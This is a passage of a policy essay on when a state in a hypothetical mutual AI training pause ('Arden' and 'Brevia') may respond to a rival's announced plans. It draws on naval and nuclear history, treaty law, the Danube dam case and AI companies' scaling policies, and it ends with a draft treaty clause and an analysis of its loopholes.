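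More than a year after Trump's post, Russia appears to have lost nothing by waiting. A Russian test in November 2025 would probably have ended the moratorium for everyone. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes specialists who agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up, and the same reasoning applies to a Russian one. China has the most left to learn, since it has held only about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. If China and Russia are testing in secret, however, the United States is already losing something by holding back, though nobody outside those governments can say how much.

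### Japan's secret battleships

In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and, at first, to 14-inch guns. Japan had walked out of the conference in January and was already leaving the older naval treaties, so from 1937 no agreement restricted what it could build. Its refusal to accept the 14-inch limit allowed the signatories to move to 16-inch guns in 1937. They had also expected that a country outside the treaty might build larger ships, and the treaty let each of them exceed its limits in that case, as far as its own security required.

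By the start of 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building something much bigger. On 5 February the three governments asked it to confirm, by 20 February, that it would not build beyond the treaty limits. They warned that without this assurance they would have to assume it was doing so. Japan refused a week later. It denied having plans that would threaten other countries, but said it saw no reason to share information while the powers would not agree to a fair limit on the total size of their fleets.

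The suspicion was correct. Japan had laid the keel of the battleship *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, three months before the question, and it began the *Musashi* in March 1938. Each ship was to displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18.1-inch guns, the largest ever mounted on a battleship.

Japan's refusal told its rivals more than an announcement would have done, because they had asked for something that an innocent government could easily have given. But it wasn't proof. Japan resented its inferior position under the earlier treaties and might have refused out of pride. Suppose the Americans had put the chance of oversized ships at 50%, and thought that Japan would refuse with probability 0.95 if it was building them and 0.4 if it was not. The refusal would have raised their estimate to

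(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 70%.

These figures are invented, but they show why a refusal can justify a limited response without settling the matter.

The three governments consulted each other and, on 30 June 1938, signed a protocol that raised the limit for battleships to 45,000 tons but kept the rest of the treaty. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. The governments underestimated the *Yamato*, which was about 40% heavier than the new limit allowed. American intelligence did not learn the true size of its guns until the end of the war.

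Because a battleship takes years to build, waiting would have left the United States further behind Japan. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, and the first American ship built to the new limit, the *Iowa*, followed in February 1943. If Washington had waited until the *Yamato* was launched in August 1940, and had then taken as long as it actually did, the *Iowa* would have entered service in the spring of 1945. The delay would hardly have mattered, because American aircraft sank the *Musashi* in October 1944 and the *Yamato* in April 1945, and neither ship ever fought an *Iowa*-class battleship. In 1938, though, few admirals expected aircraft to make battleships obsolete so quickly.

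### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. Khrushchev then claimed for several years that the Soviet Union was mass-producing these missiles. In November 1959 he said a single factory had made 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

American intelligence had little evidence with which to check him. Its estimates fell as better information came in:

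| Date of the American estimate | Soviet ICBMs it considered likely or possible |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by the middle of 1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

By later accounts, the Soviet Union had about four operational launchers at the time of the last estimate, so the forecast of February 1960 had been 35 to 50 times too high. Khrushchev's boasts were only one cause of the error. Analysts knew that the rocket worked and assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many as its factories could produce. But the rocket was too cumbersome to make a good weapon, and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better one. The boasts made the high estimates easier to believe, and American politicians repeated them, including Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

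The United States recovered its first usable satellite pictures in August 1960, and a year later it had photographed enough of the Soviet Union to rule out a large hidden missile force. President Eisenhower had resisted calls for a crash programme but did expand missile production. The United States would have lost nothing by holding back until it had this evidence, although Eisenhower could not have known that in 1958.

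Kennedy went further in March 1961, raising the planned number of submarines carrying Polaris missiles from 19 to 29 and doubling the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. That year Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

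Khrushchev was only partly responsible for the build-up. McNamara had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles well after the September estimate had shown how few missiles the Soviet Union had. The Air Force had wanted many more, and Congress expected a large programme. An exaggerated threat had started the build-up, which continued after the threat had disappeared because by then the programme had other supporters.

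The boasts also harmed the Soviet Union, which was now far behind a rival it had frightened. Many historians think this was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. His successors built ICBMs rapidly, passed the American total around 1970 and had about 1,600 in the mid-1970s. The Soviet lead that Khrushchev had invented was now real, but both sides had far more weapons than when he first claimed it.

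### True statements, pretexts and the cost of waiting

The moratorium of 1958–1961 appears twice in the comparison because it contains two very different announcements.

| Statement | Did it come true? | Was it the real reason for what the other side, or the speaker, did next? | Cost of waiting for an act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US missiles for Germany (2024) | No, Washington shelved the plan in 2026 | Mostly a pretext for Russia | Little, since Russia already had missiles |
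| Eisenhower: "free to resume" (1959) | No American test for 20 months | Nobody acted on it | None |
| Soviet announcement of tests (1961) | Yes, within two days | Moscow's stated reasons were largely pretexts; Kennedy acted on the explosions | Six days, plus months for lack of preparation |
| Trump on nuclear testing (2025) | No known test by mid-November 2026 | No government has openly acted on it | None so far |
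| Japan's refusal to answer (1938) | Its denial of any threat was misleading | Yes, for the three treaty powers | Up to two years in building battleships |
| Khrushchev's boasts (1957–1960) | No | Partly, alongside domestic politics | None, as it turned out |

The Soviet plan of August 1961 was the only one its author carried out. Unlike the others, it named the forbidden act itself, came from the government that controlled the weapons and followed weeks of preparation. Even then, Kennedy lost little by waiting for the explosions before he responded. Japan's case is the best argument for acting before a weapon is finished, but the treaty powers first asked Japan a question and set a deadline. When Japan refused to answer, they raised their own limits instead of scrapping the treaty.

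Comparing dates makes a pretext easier to recognise. Russia was returning to missile production before the German plan became public, and Khrushchev decided on new tests long after the French tests he complained about. Such timing only suggests a pretext, because a government that fears a breach may sensibly prepare before it has proof, as the United States should have done before 1961. Russia's preparations, however, included firing the new missile in a war. If Arden restarted within a week of Brevia's announcement, Brevia could reasonably suspect that Arden's laboratories had been waiting for an excuse.

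Like the AI plans, these cases are not a random sample, since governments must have ignored many weapons plans that nobody now writes about. The table therefore can't show how often announcements are false, but it does show that serious governments have badly misread a rival's statements.

### How far missiles and ships resemble AI

The comparison with AI is closest where equipment has several uses. The American launchers that Russia complained about can hold different kinds of weapons, much as a data centre can train a model or run one. In October 2020 Putin suggested that Russia inspect American missile-defence launchers in Poland and Romania to confirm that they could not fire offensive missiles. In return, American inspectors could have checked that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea. Arden and Brevia would need a similar exchange for their data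 centres. A battleship is a weaker comparison because it has no civilian use that could innocently explain secrecy about it, whereas a company that refuses to say what its data centre is for may simply be protecting trade secrets.

The dispute over low-yield tests may be an even better guide to AI than the missile gap is. Analysts could use satellite images to correct the missile estimates because ICBM sites were large enough to see and count. Satellites can't show what the chips in a data centre are doing, and a small nuclear explosion is hard to distinguish from an earthquake or a chemical blast at a distance. In both cases someone has to inspect the site, and the parties need to have agreed to inspections before a suspicion arises.

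A large AI training run can take only about a week, much less time than most of these weapons required. The *Yamato* took more than four years to build, and the United States would need about three to prepare a full nuclear test. Brevia's new halls would take as long to build as battleships, but a breach using its existing chips would be more like the Soviet tests of 1961, which followed weeks of hidden preparation and came with almost no public warning. Kennedy's experience suggests that Arden would then depend on how quickly its own laboratories could restart.

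A lead may also matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. The United States could tolerate more than 50 Soviet tests because it still had enough weapons to deter an attack, and after the first few hundred ICBMs, each additional missile made little difference. If a lead in AI compounds, waiting would be riskier than the historical cases suggest. A false alarm could also do more harm. The missile gap led to an expensive arsenal, while an unnecessary AI race might produce systems that nobody can control.

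Finally, in all five cases governments spoke about weapons that they owned or meant to buy. Many of the largest AI announcements come from companies, which may be trying to impress investors. A statement by OpenAI or Alibaba during a pause would therefore be weaker evidence of a national decision than Trump's post was, and that post has so far led to no known nuclear test.

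## What do treaty law and existing AI policies allow on the strength of a stated intention?

In most of the historical cases, each government decided for itself whether a rival's words had released it from a promise. Arden would have less freedom if it and Brevia had made their pause a treaty. International law lets a state end a treaty when the other side has broken or openly renounced it, but almost never because the other side seems to be getting ready to break it.

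### When a state may stop keeping a treaty

The general rules on ending treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). China is a party to it, while the United States signed but never ratified it. However, the International Court of Justice regards these rules as largely customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

Under Article 60, a material breach by one party to a two-party treaty entitles the other to end the treaty or suspend it. A party commits a material breach if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose or repudiates the treaty, which in ordinary usage means clearly declaring that it will no longer keep its commitment. A statement alone can therefore release the other side, but only if it renounces the treaty. Brevia's finance minister announced a $400 billion computing project but has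 not renounced the treaty.

If other countries had joined the pause, Arden would normally need their unanimous agreement to end it. The exception is for treaties in which one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others. After such a breach, any party may suspend the treaty for itself. Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as the example, and an AI pause would very probably qualify too.

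Article 65 also requires a state that wants to end a treaty to notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in cases of "special urgency", allow at least three months for objections. That exception would presumably cover a rival's training run but not a building project that will take two years.

A government that wrongly treats a stated intention as grounds for ending the pause may itself be in breach. If Arden declared the pause over because of Brevia's computing plan, and the plan was not a valid ground, Arden's declaration would be a repudiation. Brevia could then lawfully restart, even though Arden had meant only to protect itself.

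### The dams on the Danube

The best-known case on preparing to break a treaty arose from a 1977 agreement between Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build and run a joint system of dams on the Danube, for electricity, flood control and shipping. Hungary stopped work on its dam at Nagymaros in May 1989, fearing for the environment and for Budapest's drinking water, and later abandoned it. Czechoslovakia had almost finished its power plant at Gabčíkovo and warned that it would go ahead alone. Its plan, known as Variant C, was to dam the Danube where it owned both banks and send most of the water through its own canal.

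Czechoslovakia told Hungary in July 1991 that it had decided to go ahead, and it began building in November. In April 1992 its prime minister refused to halt the work but wrote that there was still time to reach an agreement before the river was dammed, which was due by the end of October. On 19 May Hungary gave notice that it would end the treaty six days later. Czechoslovakia dammed the river between 23 and 27 October and diverted 80–90% of its water.

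The International Court of Justice ruled in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) that Hungary had no right to abandon its works in 1989 and that Czechoslovakia had no right to divert the Danube. But the court found that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build Variant C, the works for the diversion, during the eleven months before it diverted the river.

The International Court of Justice reasoned that states often prepare for a wrongful act before committing it, and that such preparations are "not to be confused with the act or offence itself". Czechoslovakia had worked only on its own territory, and it could still have abandoned the new dam if the two governments had reached an agreement. It did not break the treaty until it diverted the water, so Hungary's notice in May was premature and the treaty remained in force.

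This ruling goes further than would be needed to rule out early action by Arden. Hungary had to wait even though Czechoslovakia had announced its dam, authorised it, half built it and given a date for using it, whereas Brevia has only announced its data halls. In both cases, a long build comes before a short final step. The dam took eleven months to build and five days to close, and Brevia would need two years for its halls and perhaps a week for a training run.

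There are two reasons not to apply the judgment to AI too confidently. First, Czechoslovakia insisted throughout that the treaty was in force and offered several times to negotiate. If it had declared that it no longer accepted the treaty, Hungary could have argued that this was a repudiation, and the Court might have decided differently. Second, Hungary had itself breached the treaty earlier by abandoning its works. The Court held that this had damaged Hungary's right to end the treaty, and would have done so even if Czechoslovakia had already committed a serious breach.

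The other reason is that a late response to a dam can still help. The judges ruled almost five years after the diversion and could still order the two states to negotiate, run the dam jointly and compensate each other. If Brevia used five years of forbidden training to build a vastly more powerful AI, a ruling in Arden's favour would be nearly useless. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so a treaty between them would need its own way of settling disputes.

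A breach does not end a treaty automatically. Czechoslovakia could have ended the 1977 treaty when Hungary abandoned its works, but instead demanded that Hungary resume them. The Court also refused to find that the treaty had ended merely because both sides had broken it. Arden could likewise keep the pause after a small violation, as Eisenhower did after the Soviet tests of November 1958.

### Other legal excuses

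Hungary also argued that it had acted out of necessity. International law allows this excuse only in exceptional cases, when a state faces a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and has no other way to avert it. The Court accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but held that fear of a possible danger was not enough. A distant danger can count as imminent only if it is already certain. Arden would have to prove that Brevia's project made a breach certain and that only a restart could protect Arden, which would be very hard while inspectors could still visit the halls. Even a valid plea of necessity does not end the treaty, and the state must comply again once the danger has passed.

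A state can also respond to a violation with a countermeasure, an act that would normally be unlawful. But the other state must already have done something wrong, so an announced plan does not qualify. The injured state must first have asked the other to stop, and its response must be proportionate. The response should also be reversible, because its purpose is to bring the other state back into compliance. A restart would be hard to reverse, since Arden could hardly unlearn what it had discovered during the restart, even if it switched off its data centres again.

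Finally, a fundamental change of circumstances can end a treaty if the parties did not foresee it and it radically transforms what they still have to do. The Court rejected this argument too, although Hungary cited the end of communism in both countries. Arden's argument would probably also fail, because anyone who negotiated an AI pause would foresee that the other side might build data centres.

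### Promises that are not treaties

None of these rules would apply if the pause were only a political pledge. The Vienna Convention covers written agreements between states that are "governed by international law". Two presidents who announce a shared intention to stop training, but make clear that they are accepting no legal duties, have not made such an agreement. Either could restart at any time because of a speech, a rumour or a change of mind. The other might call this bad faith but would have no legal claim.

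The first AI pause may well be a political pledge rather than a treaty. An American president can make such a pledge without Senate approval, and the 1958 nuclear test moratorium and Russia's missile moratorium were both promises made outside any treaty. A pledge could include rules on when either side may restart. Those rules would have only political force, but a government that ignored them would find it harder to persuade its allies that the other side was to blame.

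The line between a pledge and a treaty is not always clear. An agreement can be a treaty even if its title is "joint statement". A government can also bind itself through a unilateral public statement. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had taken on a legal duty when its president and ministers publicly promised to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Arden and Brevia should therefore put in writing whether each is free to leave the pause.

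### Asking for an assurance

Treaty law gives a worried government few options between doing nothing and claiming a breach. American contract law has an intermediate option that might suit a pause better. It comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of trade rules that nearly all states have adopted.

Suppose a bakery has ordered flour for delivery in June, and in April it hears that the mill is running out of money. The mill has broken no promise yet. The New York State Senate's *Right to Adequate Assurance of Performance* sets out section 2-609, which lets a party with "reasonable grounds for insecurity" demand in writing an adequate assurance that the other will perform. Until it receives one, it may suspend its own performance if this is commercially reasonable, so the bakery could hold back a payment due in May. If the mill gives no adequate assurance within a reasonable time of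 at most 30 days, it has repudiated the contract (Maine Legislature).

Section 2-610 applies when the mill openly refuses to deliver. The bakery may then wait a reasonable time in case the mill reconsiders, or treat the contract as broken at once, even though June has not arrived. Either way, it may suspend its own performance. LexisNexis' *Anticipatory Repudiation and Adequate Assurance of Future Performance* notes that the Code also lets the mill take back its refusal until its next delivery is due, unless the bakery has already cancelled or relied on the refusal, for instance by buying flour elsewhere.

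A party to a contract can lose money by misjudging whether the other side has refused to perform. If the other side's statement was not clear and unequivocal, the party has no excuse for stopping its own performance. But if the statement was a repudiation, a seller who carries on may be unable to recover the money it spends afterwards. *Remedies Available to the Nondefaulting Party* therefore advises a seller who is unsure to demand an assurance. Arden's cabinet has the same difficulty with Brevia's announcement, and it would risk much less by asking Brevia for an assurance than by restarting the paused work.

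Governments have no general right to suspend their obligations to each other until they receive an adequate assurance, though they can create such a right in a treaty. Companies in the United States and China are already familiar with a similar right, because both countries have joined a United Nations convention on international sales that lets a party that doubts the other will perform suspend its own performance until it receives an adequate assurance. Governments have also requested assurances with a deadline, as in 1938, when the naval powers gave Japan about two weeks to confirm that it was not building oversized battleships.

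The device needs three changes before it would suit an AI pause.

- The bakery can suspend a payment without doing much harm, because it can always pay later. If Arden suspended its side of the pause, it would be training. While it waits for an answer, it should only be free to prepare, for example by recalling researchers and getting its data centres ready.
- A mill can offer a bank guarantee, and a court can decide whether the guarantee is good enough. Brevia's word alone would be cheap talk, so an adequate assurance would have to include inspections, and the parties would have to agree in advance what counts as enough.
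- Thirty days is too long. In the earlier example, where Brevia resumed training on existing chips in month 24, Arden had about three weeks to spare. If it had first waited 30 days for an answer and made no preparations, it would have been about a week too late.

### Leaving with notice

Most arms control treaties also let a party leave even if nobody has broken them. The usual clause allows a state to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give notice and describe the events. Finke surveyed eight agreements or pairs of agreements and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early.

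| Agreement | Reason needed | Notice | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | None | Two years | Japan, in December 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Extraordinary events | Three months | North Korea, in 1993 (reversed) and 2003 (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Extraordinary events | Six months | United States, in December 2001 |
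| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Extraordinary events | Three months | Nobody |
| START (1991) | Extraordinary events | Six months | Nobody |
| New START (2010) | Extraordinary events | Three months | Nobody, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | None | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Extraordinary events | Twelve months | Nobody |

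(Finke gives the notice period of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of that treaty sets it at three.)

Such a clause would let a state leave on the strength of a stated intention. The state judges for itself whether an event is extraordinary, and the event doesn't have to be a violation or even something the other party did. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush cited future missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states and did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. If a forecast about other countries was enough to justify leaving that treaty, Brevia's $400 billion plan would be enough under this clause too.

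The notice period is then the main protection against a false alarm. It gives Brevia time to explain itself and Arden time to reconsider, as North Korea did in 1993. But it can be abused. When North Korea left for good in 2003, it argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993 and could leave almost immediately. A good clause would require a state that reverses its withdrawal to serve the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

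Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement that would last five years and that the parties could extend by two years. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers had analysed. Finke chose it because a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up and start building. That country could finish in as little as four months, and the signatories would need to be free of the agreement before then. If no such country existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because states have used these clauses in controversial ways.

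Finke's reasoning therefore gives little support for using the clause against another signatory, such as Brevia, over an announced building project. A signatory that has agreed to inspections can show what its new halls are for, but an outsider has no obligation to do so.

Four months' notice would also be too slow against a secret breach. If Brevia resumed training in month 24 and Arden took three months to detect it, Arden could not respond until seven months after the breach. In Gan's main calibration, Brevia would have caught up after 5.7 months. An AI agreement would therefore need a separate rule that let Arden respond at once to forbidden training.

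Notice raises a further problem in a two-party pause because it is itself a statement of intent, and a more definite one than most national plans. Arden could finish its preparations in private, give notice and start training on the first day it was free to. Brevia would have four months to get ready, which should be enough if its restart also takes about two months. A much shorter notice period would give the side that left first a head start.

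### How AI policies treat a rival's plans

AI companies have faced a smaller version of the same question. Several have promised to hold back in some circumstances and then had to decide what to do if a competitor does not.

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The May 2025 version included an exception in a footnote. If a competitor without equivalent safeguards had passed a dangerous level of capability, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, and this created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself. It would also admit how large the overall risk was and urge the American government to act.

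Anthropic didn't have to wait for the competitor to finish its model. But "on track" and "imminently" describe real progress, so a roadmap with a date two years away would hardly qualify. A press release would matter only as evidence of what the competitor was doing. On paper, lowering the required security standard was also a milder step than ending a pause. In practice it could have had the same effect, since Anthropic had promised to stop training above a certain level until its security met the standard, and a lower standard would have let it continue.

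Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". A highly capable model is broadly one that could replace Anthropic's research staff or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. The company promises to delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

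This makes a competitor's plans more important than they were in 2025. Anthropic previously had to show that a competitor was about to catch up, but now it only has to lack clear evidence that none will. If a competitor announced a highly capable model for the spring, Anthropic could reasonably say it no longer had such evidence, even if the competitor later missed its date, as xAI did with Grok 5.

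Anthropic's rule puts the burden of proof on the case for stopping, while a reciprocal pause would need it on the case for restarting. If "clear evidence" means being 90% sure, Anthropic may continue when there is just over a 10% chance that a competitor will soon catch up. With Gan's payoffs, Arden should be at least 79% sure of a breach before it restarts. Anthropic's rule makes some sense for a company whose competitors have promised it nothing, but between two states that had both agreed to stop, it would let either one restart as soon as it had serious doubts about the other.

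The policy also commits Anthropic to delay its own models if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then hold its models back until they are at least as safe. This commitment also requires Anthropic to judge what competitors will soon do, but here their good behaviour would add to its duties.

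Anthropic also remains free to pause when its policy does not require it, as the company made explicit in an April 2026 update. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause is much narrower than a halt to training. A competitor could not safely rely on the policy's wording for long, since Anthropic issued five versions of it between February and July 2026.

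OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a stricter test. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another developer had built or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It also had to publicly acknowledge relaxing them, judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Even a precise announcement by a competitor could not meet this test.

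*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for states. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, and its bans would apply to acts. No one could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and training runs above 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and inspections to detect such research.

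Limits that low would leave almost no time to react once a run had begun. The whole Abilene site, running at a third of its rated speed, would pass 10^24 operations in about 25 minutes. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities, so a hidden data centre would be a violation even before it trained anything.

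The Danube judgment is consistent with this approach. Czechoslovakia's preparations were lawful because the treaty did not prohibit them, but states can agree to prohibit preparations too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans both the use of chemical weapons and military preparations to use them. Under the limits Scher and colleagues propose, Brevia could announce its $400 billion project and build it under inspection. It would break the agreement if it filled the halls with chips and kept the inspectors out.

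### A sample clause

Article 60 allows the parties to write special rules into a treaty, and they can put whatever they like in a political pledge. The following clause is an original draft that assumes a pause on training between two states that have already agreed on inspections.

1. *Declaration.* If a party's head of state, head of government or foreign minister declares that the party will no longer keep the pause, the other party may resume training seven days later. It may not do so if the declaring party has by then withdrawn the declaration in writing and admitted inspectors. A party may withdraw only one declaration in any two years.
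2. *Incompatible plan.* If a party's government adopts a plan that it cannot carry out without forbidden training during the pause, the other party may demand an assurance. Within 14 days, and before any training date in the plan, the first party must correct the plan in writing and open every site where the training could take place to inspectors. If it does both, the assurance is adequate. If it does not, the other party may resume training.
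3. *Preparation.* A party that has demanded an assurance may prepare to resume training, but may not train. It must tell the other party what it is preparing, and it may keep those preparations in place after it receives the assurance.
4. *Compatible plan.* Any other plan, budget, contract or building project leaves the pause in force. The other party may ask questions and send inspectors under the usual rules, but may not cite the plan as a reason to withdraw.
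5. *Companies.* If a company announces forbidden training, the other party may demand that the company's government order it to stop and admit inspectors to the site. The deadlines and consequences are the same as for an incompatible government plan.
6. *Breach.* Nothing in this clause delays a response to forbidden training that has already begun.

The sample clause deliberately defines a declaration narrowly. In 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was "free to resume" nuclear tests, but not that it would. The Soviet Union could not have treated this as a declaration under the clause, so the moratorium would have survived. The Soviet announcement of August 1961 would have counted as a declaration, but the first explosion followed within two days, so the rule on breaches would have freed Kennedy to resume testing before the seven days were over.

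### Three announcements

| Brevia's announcement | What Arden may do at once | When Arden may train |
|---|---|---|
| A $400 billion data-centre project | Ask what the halls are for and inspect them | Not on the strength of this announcement |
| A national target date for superintelligence that falls within the pause | Demand a corrected plan and inspections, and prepare | After 14 days without an adequate assurance |
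| A company's plan to start training a more capable model on 1 March | Demand an order to stop and an inspection, and prepare | After 14 days or on 1 March, whichever comes first, if Brevia's government has not complied |

The data-centre project is the easiest case, because Brevia can finish every hall and run only existing models in them. The case would be harder if the finance minister added that the halls would train the world's most capable model next year. Brevia would then have to correct that part of the project, because it is incompatible with the pause, but could carry on building.

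Whether the target date conflicts with the pause depends on how long the pause lasts. If the pause runs until 2030, Brevia can't keep both the pause and a promise of superintelligence by 2029, but it could keep both if the target were 2035. An open-ended pause is harder to judge, since Brevia might say it expected the parties to agree to lift the pause before the target date. The clause would not settle that argument, but Arden could insist that Brevia write the condition into its plan. The word "superintelligence" has no legal effect by itself here, so a change of vocabulary alone, like the one Trump ordered in September 2026, would not count.

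The company's announcement of a training run is the smallest of the three and the most urgent. The company has given a date for a forbidden act, and the run might take only a week, so Arden can't wait 14 days if the company plans to start in three. But the company isn't a party to the pause. Brevia's government may have learned of the plan from the same press release as Arden, and may be willing to stop it. If it does, Arden will have learned that Brevia will restrain its own companies.

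### Loopholes

Brevia could avoid most of the clause by adding a sentence to every plan promising to do nothing that the pause forbids. The plan would then be compatible on paper, whatever Brevia intended. No wording can prevent this, because the clause deals with statements and a government can always make a harmless one. Arden would have to rely on its inspectors to find out whether the promise was true. The rule on declarations has a similar gap because it covers only a narrow list of officials. Brevia's defence minister could repeatedly say the pause was over without triggering the rule. Arden could ask the foreign minister whether that was government policy, but the draft would not oblige Brevia to reply. The parties could close this gap by requiring an answer within seven days and treating silence as an incompatible plan.

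Arden could abuse the clause too. It might demand assurances constantly, either to look inside Brevia's data centres or hoping that Brevia would eventually miss a deadline. To prevent this, the parties could allow only one demand about each plan unless new facts emerged, and list all the plans that already existed when the pause began. Arden might also dismiss every answer as unconvincing, so the draft defines an adequate assurance by two things Brevia must do, not by whether Arden feels reassured. The parties could still disagree about whether a plan was incompatible with the pause. A panel with members from both countries and a neutral chair could give a non-binding opinion within a week.

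Allowing a side to prepare to restart is the riskiest permission in the draft. Suppose Brevia publishes an incompatible plan in month 24 and secretly resumes training on existing chips the same day. Arden demands an assurance and receives a false one, but has its laboratories ready two months later. When Arden detects the training in month 27, it can restart immediately with about 2.7 months to spare, compared with three weeks if it hadn't prepared. But if Brevia was honest, it now faces a rival that could restart overnight. Brevia would probably want to make the same preparations, and the draft gives it no right to. A fairer version would let both sides prepare to the same agreed level from the first day.

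The largest loophole would be a separate right to withdraw for extraordinary events, if the agreement included one. Arden could call Brevia's data centres such an event and leave with four months' notice. The draft forbids this for compatible plans, but a government that wanted to leave would only have to find another reason, and under the usual wording it would judge that reason itself. The parties could limit withdrawal to events involving countries outside the pause, which was the danger Finke had in mind. Neither could then leave because of something the other had merely announced, and a government that feared falling behind might refuse to sign.
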